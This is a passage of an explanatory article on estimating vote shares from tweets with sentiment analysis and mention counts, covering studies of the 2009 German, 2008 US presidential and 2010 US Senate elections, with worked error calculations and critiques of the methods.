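# Positive tweets as votes: how sentiment analysis has been used to estimate voter preference

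## From a tweet to an estimated vote

On Twitter, known as X since 2023, people post short public messages called tweets, which were originally limited to 140 characters. Since 2010, researchers have tried to estimate election results from tweets, hoping to do so more cheaply and quickly than with an opinion poll. In a typical study, they collect tweets that name a party or candidate in the weeks before a vote, use a program to sort them into positive, negative and neutral, and convert the totals into percentages. They assume that a positive tweet about a party, or in a looser version any tweet that is not negative, can stand for a vote. Some estimates have come within two percentage points of the result, while others have missed by more than ten.

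Someone might tweet, "Great speech by the Greens tonight. Finally someone who understands trains." A researcher who counts this tweet as a vote for the Greens makes eight assumptions.

1. The tweet is about the party. Researchers usually find tweets by searching for names, and names are ambiguous. In German, "Linke" is a party and also the ordinary word for the left; "Piraten" can be a party or the men who board ships.
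2. The wording is positive. "Great" suggests so, unless the author is being sarcastic.
3. The praise is for the party. Here it is for a speech, and perhaps only for the speaker.
4. The author favours the party. A conservative can admire a Green speech. Researchers use the word stance for an author's position for or against a named target, and sentiment for how positive, negative or neutral the wording is. The two can differ.
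5. The author prefers the Greens to every other party, although the same person may have praised the Social Democrats an hour earlier.
6. The author may vote, which rules out foreigners, children, press offices and automated accounts.
7. The author will vote.
8. The author resembles the voters who do not tweet, closely enough to stand in for them.

Estimating votes from tweets can go wrong in three ways. The program can misread a tweet, for example by taking sarcasm for praise. A researcher can also infer the wrong vote from a tweet that was read correctly, as when a lifelong conservative praises the Greens and is counted as a Green voter. Better sentiment analysis would not fix that error. Finally, even a perfect record of how tweeters voted would give the wrong election result if tweeters as a group vote differently from everybody else.

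Few researchers would defend all eight steps for any single tweet, but they hope the mistakes cancel out in the totals. O'Connor and colleagues, who scored tweets about American politics in 2010, argued this explicitly. Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, objected in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) that the mistakes may not fall equally on all sides. If a third of the praise for every party comes from people who will not vote for it, the parties' shares stay the same. But if the figure is a third for one party and two thirds for another, the shares change, and collecting more tweets does not correct the error.

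### How a program reads tone

Sentiment analysis is the automatic sorting of texts by tone. The simplest method uses a polarity lexicon, a list of words marked as positive or negative. The program looks up each word of the tweet and counts the positive and negative ones. In the invented tweet it finds "great", perhaps also "understands", and no negative word, so it classifies the tweet as positive. It also classifies the sarcastic "Great, another Green tax" as positive. "Great that the Greens lost" has one positive and one negative word, so the result depends on how the researcher treats ties. O'Connor and colleagues allowed a tweet to count as both positive and negative.

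A trained classifier instead learns from hundreds or thousands of tweets that people have labelled by hand. It gives each word or phrase a weight based on how much more often it appears under one label than another, then labels a new tweet by combining the weights of the words in it. It can learn campaign slang and hashtags that no general word list contains, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes and can't recognise slogans coined after the labelling. Among the election studies that Gayo-Avello reviewed in 2012, only two, on Ireland and the Netherlands, used trained classifiers. The others that measured tone used lexicons.

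In their basic form, both methods give the whole tweet a single label. This label shows whether the wording is positive (step 2 above), but not who is being praised.

### Rules for turning tweets into vote shares

Once the tweets have labels, somebody has to decide what counts as a vote. Write N(p) for the number of tweets that name party p, Pos(p) for the number of those that are positive, and Neg(p) for the number that are negative. Σ means the sum over all parties in the comparison. Four rules cover most of the early work and its variants:

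- Mention count: share of p = N(p) / Σ N
- Positive-tweet rule: share of p = Pos(p) / Σ Pos
- Non-negative rule: share of p = (N(p) − Neg(p)) / Σ (N − Neg)
- One vote per user: each user's inferred vote goes to the party that the user praises in the largest number of tweets, and share of p = users whose inferred vote is p / all users with an inferred vote

The mention count ignores tone. Unlike the positive-tweet rule, the non-negative rule also counts neutral tweets, such as headlines and links to news stories, as votes. The per-user rule gives each user one vote, however many tweets they post, but it needs a further decision for users who praise several parties equally. Gayo-Avello also describes a version of this rule without sentiment, which assigns each user's vote to the party they mention most.

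To compare an estimate with a result, most authors use the mean absolute error, or MAE. It is the average gap between estimated and actual shares, with the direction of the gap ignored:

MAE = (1/k) × Σ |estimated share − actual share|, where k is the number of parties.

Suppose three parties compete. Party A appears in 500 tweets, of which 90 are positive and 260 negative. Party B appears in 300, with 135 positive and 60 negative, and party C in 200, with 75 positive and 80 negative. The 300 positive tweets come from 100 users, of whom 36 praise A most, 44 praise B most and 20 praise C most. On election day A wins 42% of the vote, B 35% and C 23%.

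| Rule | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention count | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5.3 |
| Positive-tweet rule | 30 | 45 | 25 | 8.0 |
| Non-negative rule | 40 | 40 | 20 | 3.3 |
| One vote per user | 36 | 44 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Actual result | 42 | 35 | 23 | |

For the mention count, the gaps are 8, 5 and 3 points, which add up to 16 and average 5.3. Using the same thousand tweets, one rule puts A ahead, two put B ahead, and the fourth shows a tie. The rule that shows a tie has the smallest MAE in the table, while the mention count picks the correct winner but has a larger MAE. MAE also makes estimates that cover many tiny parties look more accurate than they are, since an estimate of 0.5% for a party that wins 1% adds almost nothing to the total error.

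The arithmetic can't show which counting rule is right. In the survey *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, Gayo-Avello (2012) complained that the field had no accepted way of "counting votes" and asked researchers to define a vote and defend the definition before using it.

### Germany 2009

Before the French presidential election of 2007, Jean Véronis counted how often the press named each candidate, and the counts predicted the result better than many polls. A group at the Technical University of Munich applied the idea to Twitter for the German federal election of 27 September 2009.

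Welpe, Sandner and Tumasjan published their first study, *Merkel, Steinmeier & Co. im Twitter-Äther* (2009), six days before the vote. They analysed 129,077 tweets from late June to mid-September and remarked that the number of tweets per party looked much like the current polls, apart from the gap between the liberal FDP and the Greens, but they did not turn the counts into a forecast. They also mentioned a website, Wahlgetwitter, that already tallied approval by collecting tweets in which users had typed a plus or a minus after a party's name, as in "#CDU+". The Munich researchers thought this too narrow, because few tweets carried such marks and a plus or minus records only one dimension of feeling.

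Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues made the practice famous with *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), which used 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009 that named either a party in the German parliament or one of its prominent politicians. They calculated each party's share of all party mentions and compared it with the party's share of the vote. Mentions and votes ranked the six parties in the same order, and the mean absolute error was 1.65 points. The last polls by six institutes had errors of between 1.1 and 1.7 points. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), a study of a British election, calls this the first published attempt to estimate a national result from Twitter, though similar work appeared at about the same time. In 2010 a Japanese conference paper reported that the most-mentioned candidate had won in more than 80% of constituencies, and the British website Tweetminster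 reported an average error of 1.75 points for that year's general election.

The German figure was not a forecast in the sense of an estimate fixed and published before the vote, and it did not involve sentiment. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) write in *Election forecasts with Twitter*, the journal version, that the number of mentions is "not a sentiment measure" and reflects only the attention a party attracts. One of their randomly chosen examples, "Only a matter of time until the SPD dissolves", counted for the Social Democrats like any other tweet about them. A tweet that named several parties counted once for each. Roughly 70,000 tweets produced 102,666 party mentions, so the average tweet counted as about one and a half votes.

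The Munich group knew that Twitter users resembled voters poorly. In a survey two months after the election, German Twitter users were 64% male, 31 years old on average and mostly university graduates. The group argued that such a count could still come near the result because Twitter works somewhat like a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of an event and the price combines what they know. Retweets and follower numbers would take the place of prices, spreading good information and burying bad. The paper offers little evidence that this mechanism produced the shares. About 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the messages, and accounts with a party's name in their own, such as "SPDBerlin", named that party in over 80% of their tweets. The group was surprised that heavy users had not distorted the totals and took the accurate result as a sign that individual biases had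 cancelled out, though with only one election it could not rule out luck.

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, tested how much the Munich group's result depended on choices the group had not justified. In their own collection of campaign tweets, they counted 178,825 mentions of the same six parties over the same weeks. This count did slightly better than the original, with an MAE of 1.51 points. Extending the period by eight days, to election day, raised the error to 2.13 points. Keeping the end date but starting later also raised it, to 1.82 points for a start on 27 August, 2.17 for 10 September and 3.34 for the last three days alone. Short periods contain fewer tweets and are noisier, which may explain part of the increase. But the extension to election day added tweets and still made the estimate worse, when a measure of current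 opinion should improve as the vote approaches.

Changing the list of parties undermined the result far more. Jungherr and colleagues added the Pirate Party, a young party with strong online support that the Munich group had left out because it had no seats in parliament.

| Party | Result among the six (%) | Mentions, Munich group (%) | Mentions, replication (%) | Replication with Pirates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
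| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| CSU (their Bavarian sister party) | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 24.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| FDP (liberals) | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Die Linke (socialists) | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Pirates | | | | 34.8 |
| MAE (points) | | 1.65 | 1.51 | over 9 |

With 34.8% of all mentions the Pirates would have been the largest party in Germany. They won about 2% of the vote.

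Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the defence that everyone knew the Pirates had no chance. They replied that people knew this from polls, and that a method that needs polls to decide which parties to count is not an independent way of predicting elections. The Munich group could fairly have said that the rule "parties already in parliament" can be applied without polls. In 2009 that rule happened to pick out exactly the parties that won seats, but in an election where a new party breaks through, it would give that party no votes.

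The Greens' figures also suggest a weakness in how the tweets were collected. In the pre-election study by Welpe and colleagues, the Greens had 3,372 of some 94,400 party mentions, or 3.6%. They had 8.0% in the 2010 papers and 14.2% in the replication. The two Munich data sets cover different dates, but the Greens' count more than doubled between them while the other parties' counts hardly changed, so a change in the search terms for the Greens seems the likelier cause. If the group had published its earlier counts as a forecast, the MAE would have been about 3.1 points (taking CDU and CSU together), roughly twice that of the later data.

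In *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012), the Munich group replied to its critics that data and analysis supported its original conclusions. Gayo-Avello, who is not a neutral party, found the reply unconvincing. He thought it toned down the original claims by saying that Twitter should complement polls rather than replace them, and that the prediction had not been the main finding. His first objection is a little unfair, since Tumasjan and colleagues had already written in 2010 that Twitter "may complement" polls and surveys. His second is more convincing, since the title of the 2010 paper begins "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

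The dispute left doubts about using mentions of a party to predict its votes. The method had worked once, for six parties over five particular weeks, and no one could say why a complaint about a party should predict votes for it. Jungherr and colleagues noted in passing that the original paper gave no causal link between tweets and votes. Gayo-Avello thought the success of raw counts "too good to be true", because it would mean that it didn't matter whether people praised a party or cursed it. Sentiment analysis offered a remedy that was easy to explain, because dropping the hostile tweets, or keeping only the friendly ones, makes the count look more like a count of supporters.

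Tumasjan and colleagues had also advised later researchers to analyze sentiment tweet by tweet. Their own sentiment analysis in 2009 used LIWC, a program that calculates what percentage of the words in a text belong to categories such as anger, certainty or positive emotion. They machine-translated the tweets from German into English and, because LIWC needs long texts, joined all the tweets about a party or politician into one document. This produced a profile for each party but couldn't distinguish friendly tweets from hostile ones.

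Counting only positive tweets would probably not have corrected the overestimate of the Pirates. Many people online were enthusiastic about the party, so its share might have stayed as high or risen. The Munich data also gave an early sign that positive wording may not reliably indicate support. Tumasjan and colleagues examined 82 accounts with "SPD" in their names and 57 with "CDU", whose loyalties were clear. The SPD accounts used positive words more often in tweets that mentioned the rival CDU (2.01% of words) than in tweets that mentioned the SPD (1.79%). As expected, they used more negative words when mentioning the CDU (1.40%) than the SPD (0.53%), and the CDU accounts showed the reverse pattern for negative words. The accounts were few and the differences in positive wording small, but in these data the absence of negative words indicated an author's party better than the presence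 of positive ones.

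## United States 2008: inferred votes checked against declared votes

Unlike the Munich group, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, scored tweets one at a time. They used American tweets and compared the totals with opinion polls. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University with a collection of about a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. To follow opinion of Barack Obama, they took each day's tweets containing "obama" and looked up the words in a polarity lexicon of roughly 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative entries. A tweet with at least one positive word counted as positive, and a tweet with at least one negative word counted as negative. The score for each day was a ratio:

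score = tweets with "obama" and a positive word / tweets with "obama" and a negative word

A day with 3,000 positive and 2,000 negative tweets scores 1.5. The ratio fluctuated from day to day, so the group averaged it over a longer period, usually 15 days.

O'Connor and colleagues tested whether this ratio rose and fell with the polls, without trying to convert it into a vote share. They used the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. During Obama's first year in office, the ratio correlated with his job approval in Gallup's daily poll at r = 0.73. But for the 2008 election, in which Obama ran against the Republican John McCain, the ratio had almost no correlation with Obama's support in the polls (r = −0.08).

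O'Connor and colleagues suggested that an election is harder to track than approval of one person, since people can also choose the other candidate, a third party or nobody. They had expected the tone of "mccain" tweets to worsen when the tone of "obama" tweets improved, but the two tended slightly to rise and fall together. The number of tweets tracked the polls much better than their tone did. Averaged over 15 days, the volume of tweets containing "obama" correlated with Obama's poll support at up to 0.79. But the volume of tweets containing "mccain" also correlated with Obama's support, at 0.74, so counting mentions as votes would have added votes for McCain as Obama's support rose. They thought that both names appeared more often when there was election news, and that most of the news in 2008 was good for Obama.

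### Later doubts about the approval correlation

The job approval result became the better-known half of the study, but it looks less convincing now. Obama's approval and the tone of tweets about him both fell through much of 2009, and two series that both drift downwards will correlate even if they are unrelated.

Pasek, McClain and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, repeated the comparison with 120 million tweets and Gallup data from January 2009 to September 2014. After smoothing, they found a correlation of 0.67, close to the original figure. Within one-year periods, however, the correlation averaged 0.18, and it was negative in 28% of those periods. Removing the long-term trend from the whole series also reduced it to 0.18. Tweets about the president therefore gave very little information about how his approval changed within a year.

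Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, asked how large a correlation a researcher can get from tweets that have nothing to do with the president. They tried many smoothing windows and time lags for tweets containing "Trump", kept the best combination, and got a correlation of 0.52 with Donald Trump's approval. Then they ran the same search for 497 ordinary words and symbols. About 4.6% of these produced a higher correlation than "Trump", including "wanted", "enough" and "17". The "Trump" tweets may still carry a weak political signal, but the 0.52 alone makes it look much stronger.

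O'Connor and colleagues had also found a correlation between the tone of tweets containing "jobs" and surveys of consumer confidence. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reproduced that correlation for 2008 and 2009 but found that it disappeared after 2011. They concluded that it had probably been spurious. In some of their analyses, job advertisements and tweets about Steve Jobs tracked the survey better than tweets about people's own work did.

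### The argument that errors cancel

O'Connor and colleagues knew that their program misclassified many tweets. The lexicon lists "will" as positive because of the noun, as in goodwill, but the program could not distinguish the noun from the verb, so "I will never vote for Obama" would count as positive. The group found thousands of such mistakes, though removing "will" and a few other problem words hardly changed the results.

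They nevertheless expected the mistakes to cancel out in the totals, and called the program "a noisy measurement instrument". They noted in a footnote that averaging won't remove the errors if some groups write in dialects that are harder for the program to analyze, because the errors will then depend on who is writing.

Researchers could check whether the errors cancel out in an estimate of vote share only if they knew how at least some of the tweeters had voted.

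### Four ways of inferring a user's vote

Gayo-Avello (2011), in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, had the declared votes of about 2,000 people. The title refers to the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that polled its own readers, telephone subscribers and car owners in 1936 and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by a landslide. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote.

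Gayo-Avello started collecting tweets shortly after the election of 4 November 2008, so his estimates were not forecasts. He searched for the presidential and vice-presidential candidates with "obama OR biden" and "mccain OR palin", requesting up to 100 tweets per candidate, county and day. Twitter limited the number of searches, so he concentrated on California, Texas and six swing states. He then collected the same users' older tweets, back to 1 June. This gave him about 250,000 tweets by 20,000 users. He dropped Montana because he had found only 105 users there.

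The number of users in each state closely tracked its population (r = 0.99), and the volume of tweets peaked at the party conventions and the debates. A sample can match the population and the campaign in both respects and still contain far too many supporters of one candidate. The margins of error in the seven remaining states would have been between 1.5 and 3.9 points if the users had been random samples.

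Gayo-Avello inferred one vote per user, and did so in four different ways:

- Mentions: the user votes for the candidate they name most often.
- Polarity lexicon: a tweet is positive if it has more positive than negative words, and negative in the opposite case. The user votes for the candidate with the better balance of positive and negative tweets. The word list was the one O'Connor and colleagues had used.
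- Vote & Flip: a more elaborate lexicon method, which also counts neutral words and negations such as "not" and applies a set of rules to decide the polarity of a sentence.
- Semantic orientation: the program learns phrases typical of support or opposition from users who had written things like "I will vote for...".

The phrases that semantic orientation picked out show that political support can differ greatly from positive wording. "LA Times" and "Rashid Khalidi", a scholar whom Obama's opponents used against him, were among the strongest signs of opposition to Obama, though neither phrase contains a negative word. "Paris Hilton" counted against McCain.

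Gayo-Avello checked the inferred votes against votes declared through TwitVote, a website that had asked people to tweet their vote with the hashtag #twitvote. About 9% of the users in his collection had done so on election day, and 86.6% of those users declared for Obama. For each method he calculated precision, the percentage of users assigned to a candidate who had declared for that candidate, and accuracy, the percentage of all checked users assigned correctly.

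| Method | Accuracy (%) | Precision, Obama (%) | Precision, McCain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity lexicon | 61.9 | 88.8 | 17.7 |
| Mentions | 50.7 | 82.4 | 7.8 |
| Vote & Flip | 50.6 | 92.7 | 10.7 |
| Semantic orientation | 36.7 | 92.3 | 15.6 |
| Informed random guessing | 76.8 | 86.6 | 13.4 |

The last row shows the accuracy of assigning votes at random, without reading any tweets, in proportion to the 86.6% of these users who favour Obama. This would be right 76.8% of the time (0.866² + 0.134²), and all four methods did worse. Predicting Obama for every user would have been right 86.6% of the time.

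The lexicon's precision of 88.8% for Obama therefore means little, since picking users at random would have given 86.6%. Its precision for McCain, 17.7%, was also only slightly better than chance, and more than four in five of the users it labelled as McCain voters had declared for Obama. Gayo-Avello still chose the lexicon for his state estimates because it had the highest accuracy of the four methods and the best precision for McCain. He acknowledged that no real application could rely on such a classifier.

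When an inferred vote is wrong, the check cannot show whether the program misclassified the tweets or classified them correctly and the inference still failed. To distinguish the two, people have to read the tweets and label them by hand, as researchers did for the 2010 Senate races.

### What happens to the errors in a large sample

Suppose a share p of the users really favour Obama. The method recognises a share a of his supporters and a share b of McCain's, and gives everyone else to the wrong candidate. Obama's measured share then consists of the supporters it recognised plus the McCain supporters it misplaced:

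measured share = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

The formula does not depend on the number of users. Adding users reduces random error, but the estimate converges on the measured share, which usually differs from p. The two are equal only if the method misclassifies as many Obama supporters as McCain supporters. Equal error rates do not guarantee this. If a method classifies 80% of each camp correctly and Obama has 60% support, he loses 12 points to McCain and gains 8, for a measured share of 56%.

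Gayo-Avello did not publish a and b, but they can be worked out from his figures if the lexicon assigned every checked user to one of the two candidates. Let q be the share it assigned to Obama. Accuracy is then the precision for each candidate, weighted by how many users the candidate received:

0.619 = 0.888 × q + 0.177 × (1 − q)

This gives q = 0.62, meaning that the lexicon gave Obama about 62% of the votes, although 86.6% of these people had declared for him. It follows that a is about 0.64 and b about 0.50, so the lexicon did no better than chance on McCain's supporters.

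The assumption that every user received a vote seems close to the truth. The same three figures imply that 86.3% of the users had declared for Obama, and the real number was 86.6%. The calculation also works for semantic orientation, with a startling result: that method must have given Obama only about 28% of the same people's votes. Counting mentions gave him about 58%. (The figures for Vote & Flip do not fit together in this way, perhaps because it left some users without a vote.)

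With the lexicon's values the formula becomes:

measured share = 0.50 + 0.14 × p

The method would estimate Obama's support at 50% if nobody in the sample supported him and at 64% if everybody did. Its estimate could be exactly right only if about 58% of the sample supported him.

Gayo-Avello objected to the cancellation argument in 2012, citing the gap between the lexicon's precision for Obama (88.8%) and for McCain (17.7%). The objection is right, but the gap is only weak evidence for it. The sample had so few McCain voters that even a method that correctly classified 60% of each camp would have a precision of about 91% for Obama and 19% for McCain. The values of a and b are better evidence because the size of each camp does not affect them.

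O'Connor and colleagues wanted to follow changes over time, and a biased measure can be good enough for that. If a and b stay the same, the measured share rises whenever p rises, and a large sample helps to reveal the movement. With the lexicon's values, though, a ten-point rise in Obama's support would appear as a rise of 1.4 points. A small change in how people write about the candidates, such as a week of sarcasm, could easily hide or imitate it. An estimate of vote shares also needs the level to be right, as well as the direction.

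### The state estimates

Gayo-Avello applied the lexicon to all the users in seven states. The actual results below are Obama's share of the votes cast for the two main candidates, and the last column gives the estimates after the age correction discussed later.

| State | Actual result (%) | Estimate from tweets (%) | Declared with #twitvote (%) | Estimate corrected for age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
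| California | 62.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 | 62.5 |
| Florida | 51.4 | 66.2 | 81.3 | 63.6 |
| Indiana | 50.5 | 64.7 | 87.9 | 59.1 |
| Missouri | 49.9 | 68.1 | 83.6 | 66.9 |
| North Carolina | 50.2 | 66.6 | 98.4 | 68.2 |
| Ohio | 52.3 | 59.8 | 86.6 | 58.4 |
| Texas | 44.1 | 64.4 | 77.0 | 63.4 |
| MAE (points) | | 13.1 | 35.1 | 11.6 |

The votes inferred from tweets put Obama comfortably ahead in Texas, which he lost by almost twelve points. They were also wrong about Missouri, which McCain won by 3,903 votes, according to the *Official General Election Results for United States President*. Gayo-Avello's paper mistakenly lists McCain's 50.07% share in Missouri as Obama's, but correcting this leaves the mean absolute error at 13.1 points.

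In his meta-analysis, Gayo-Avello calculated that counting mentions in the same states would have given an MAE of 15.9 points, so sentiment analysis reduced the error slightly. Repeating each state's result from the previous election would have given an MAE of 5.9 points. Tossing a coin for every user would put Obama at about 50% in every state. The MAE would then be only 3.2 points, because five of the seven states were very close.

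In California the estimate was only 0.4 points off, because two large errors nearly cancelled out. Among the Californians who declared their vote with #twitvote, 91.9% chose Obama, nearly 30 points more than in the state as a whole. The lexicon then misclassified so many Obama supporters as McCain supporters that the estimate dropped by about the same amount. Putting 91.9% into the formula above gives a measured share of about 63%, close to the published estimate of 62.7%.

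The method estimated Obama's support at between 60% and 68% in every state, regardless of how people there had voted. That range happened to include his actual result in California, about 62%. The two states where Obama did best, California and Ohio, received the two lowest estimates.

The formula is only approximate. With these values it cannot produce more than 64%, yet five states had higher estimates, up to 68.1% in Missouri. The lexicon must have worked somewhat differently from state to state, or differently for people who declared their vote than for people who did not. The declared votes are also an unreliable guide to the rest of the sample. Fewer than 300 of the checked users had declared for McCain, and the 98.4% for Obama in North Carolina probably rests on around 150 people. People who announce their vote in public may also be unusually enthusiastic about their candidate, or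 unusually sure that their friends agree. The imbalance recurred four years later, when an MIT tool that searched for "I voted for" again found Obama far ahead, as BuzzFeed News reported in *Twitter Users Say They Voted For Obama 2 To 1* (2012).

Even so, if the #twitvote users were at all typical of the sample, improving the sentiment analysis without also correcting the sample would have made the estimates worse. A program that inferred every vote perfectly would have had an MAE of about 35 points, and the lexicon's mistakes brought that down to 13.

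### Correcting the sample

Gayo-Avello reasoned similarly. His classifier greatly overstated McCain's support among the users he could check, yet the estimate for Obama was still too high, so the sample itself must have leaned towards Obama. He looked for the cause in the users' locations and ages, and in who had kept quiet.

In all seven states, Obama tended to do better in densely populated counties. In five of them, Twitter users also made up a larger share of the population in dense counties, so the sample contained too many city dwellers. In Missouri and Texas, Twitter use had almost no relation to density, yet these two states had the largest errors, which suggests that an excess of city dwellers was not the main problem.

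Gayo-Avello could check the effect of age more directly. Twitter did not record dates of birth, but he found the ages of about 2,500 users by matching their names and locations with public records. People aged 18 to 29 made up 23.7% of these users, compared with 18% of voters, and people aged 30 to 44 made up 54.5%, compared with 29% of voters. He then weighted the inferred votes so that each age group counted in proportion to its share of the electorate. Weighting by the age pattern of the 2004 election, which a forecaster could have known in advance, reduced the MAE from 13.1 to 11.6 points. Using the 2008 pattern gave practically the same figure.

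Gayo-Avello later called this a significant improvement, though that may overstate it. The corrected estimates use only the 2,500 users of known age, while the original ones use all users. He did not report unweighted estimates for the smaller group, so some of the gain may come from the change of users. More than half of the gain comes from Indiana, where the error fell from 14.2 to 8.6 points. The error grew in North Carolina, and the corrected estimates still had Obama winning Texas with 63.4%.

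The lexicon also limited how much the age weights could change the estimates. If 80% of the younger users and 60% of the older ones supported Obama, the formula above would give estimates of about 61% and 58%. Changing the mix of two groups with such similar estimates hardly changes the total. The small gain therefore doesn't show that age mattered little. The same weights might have moved the estimates much further with a better way of inferring votes.

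Gayo-Avello could not test his remaining explanation, that McCain's supporters used Twitter less or preferred not to discuss politics there, but survey evidence fits it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Pew Research Center Report Examines the Internet's Role in Campaign 2008* (2009), 26% of Obama's supporters on the internet had posted political content of their own, compared with 15% of McCain's. Weighting by age would not fully correct for such a difference, because McCain voters may be much less likely to tweet about politics than Obama voters of the same age. A researcher would also have to weight by party, which requires knowing users' political leanings before inferring their votes.

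## US Senate races 2010: what tweets labelled positive actually said

After his work on the 2008 election, Gayo-Avello joined Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj, two computer scientists at Wellesley College, to study the 2010 US Senate elections. In *How (Not) To Predict Elections* (2011), they repeated the published methods on six races and then read more than two thousand of the tweets themselves.

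The researchers' main case was the special election in Massachusetts on 19 January 2010 for the seat of the late Senator Ted Kennedy. The Democrat, Martha Coakley, had led comfortably for months, but a week before the vote a Rasmussen Reports poll put her only two points ahead of the Republican, Scott Brown (Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues, *Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority*, 2011). Brown won by 51.9% to 47.1%. The researchers had collected almost every tweet that named either candidate from 13 to 20 January, 234,697 in all. For five other contested races, decided on 2 November, they used 13,019 tweets that named the candidates, taken from a random sample of Twitter's traffic in the preceding week. They made all their estimates after the elections.

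### Counting an attack as a vote for the opponent

Metaxas and colleagues used the same polarity lexicon as O'Connor and colleagues but gave each tweet only one label, depending on whether it had more positive or more negative words, with ties counted as neutral. They left out neutral tweets and tweets that named both candidates. For candidates A and B, they then calculated:

share of A = (Pos(A) + Neg(B)) / (Pos(A) + Neg(A) + Pos(B) + Neg(B))

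Suppose candidate A has 300 positive and 200 negative tweets, and candidate B has 100 positive and 150 negative. Adding A's positive tweets to B's negative ones gives A 450 of the 750 tweets, or 60%. Counting only positive tweets would give A 300 of 400, or 75%.

In a shorter paper, *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter*, Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011) justify the formula on the grounds that these were two-party races. If everyone who tweets will vote for A or B, a person who rejects B must vote for A. That is a reasonable approximation when two candidates take nearly all the votes, though in Colorado and Nevada more than 5% of voters chose neither main candidate. It fails for people who dislike both candidates and stay at home, and for loyal supporters who complain about their own side. The formula has no clear equivalent in a multi-party election, because a tweet attacking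 one party does not show which other party the person tweeting prefers.

The table gives the Democrat's share of the vote for the two main candidates, and both estimates of it.

| Race (Democrat, Republican) | Result (%) | Mention count (%) | Error (points) | Sentiment formula (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (Coakley, Brown) | 47.6 | 53.9 | 6.3 | 46.5 | 1.1 |
| Colorado (Bennet, Buck) | 50.9 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 63.3 | 12.4 |
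| Nevada (Reid, Angle) | 53.1 | 51.2 | 1.9 | 48.4 | 4.7 |
| California (Boxer, Fiorina) | 54.1 | 57.9 | 3.8 | 47.8 | 6.3 |
| Kentucky (Conway, Paul) | 44.3 | 4.7 | 39.6 | 43.1 | 1.2 |
| Delaware (Coons, O'Donnell) | 58.6 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 38.8 | 19.8 |
| MAE | | | 17.1 | | 7.6 |

Each method correctly predicted three of the six winners, as many as coin tosses would on average. Choosing the incumbent would have been right in all three races where one stood. The mention count predicted the right winner in Kentucky despite an error of nearly 40 points, while the sentiment formula predicted the wrong one in California with an error of only 6.3 points.

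The drop in MAE from 17.1 to 7.6 points looks like a success for sentiment analysis. Most of it, however, could have come from the formula alone. Imagine a program that ignores what the tweets say and labels them at random, calling a fraction π of them positive and the rest negative. If a share v of the tweets name A, the formula gives:

estimate for A = π × v + (1 − π) × (1 − v) = 50% + (2π − 1) × (v − 50%)

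So random labels pull every estimate towards 50%. In the Massachusetts tweets that the researchers later checked by hand, about 72% of those with a positive or negative label were positive. With π = 0.72, each candidate's distance from 50% shrinks by more than half, and Conway's 4.7% in Kentucky becomes about 30%. If the same fraction applied in all six races, random labels would have produced an MAE of just over 8 points, close to the actual 7.6. As in 2008, guessing 50% in every state would have done better, with an MAE of 4.1 points, because most of these elections were close.

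When π is above 0.5, random labels cannot change which candidate is ahead. The real labels changed the leader in four races, correcting the predicted winner in Massachusetts and Colorado but making a correct prediction wrong in Nevada and California.

### Massachusetts before and after the result

Massachusetts was the formula's best race, and there the researchers could also split the tweets by time.

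| Period | Tweets naming Coakley | Tweets naming Brown | Coakley's share, mention count (%) | Coakley's share, sentiment formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six days before election day | 52,116 | 44,654 | 53.9 | 46.5 |
| Election day (20 hours) | 21,076 | 21,123 | 49.9 | 44.2 |
| After the election (10 hours) | 14,381 | 33,979 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| Whole collection | 87,573 | 99,756 | 46.7 | 41.0 |

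Over the whole collection, the mention count gives Coakley 46.7%, less than a point from her actual 47.6%, partly because it includes ten hours in which people were discussing Brown's victory. Brown received a third of all his mentions in those hours. On election day itself he was ahead by only 47 tweets, and if counting had stopped at the end of that day, Coakley would have led with 52.7% of all mentions up to then.

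The sentiment formula did best on the tweets from before election day, with an error of 1.1 points, and got worse with each later batch. Metaxas and colleagues checked the labels instead of simply publishing that low error as a success.

### Reading 2,259 tweets

To approximate one vote per resident, they checked only tweets from users who gave Massachusetts as their location and had posted exactly one tweet in the collection. They read all 2,259 of these tweets and recorded whether each supported a candidate, opposed one or was neutral. They were therefore labelling stance, whereas the program had labelled sentiment.

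| Stance according to the readers | Program: positive | Program: negative | Program: neutral | Total | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Coakley | 240 | 72 | 213 | 525 | 45.7 |
| Supports Brown | 216 | 45 | 254 | 515 | 41.9 |
| Opposes Coakley | 70 | 67 | 105 | 242 | 27.7 |
| Opposes Brown | 124 | 76 | 150 | 350 | 21.7 |
| Neutral | 249 | 82 | 296 | 627 | 47.2 |
| Total | 899 | 342 | 1,018 | 2,259 | |

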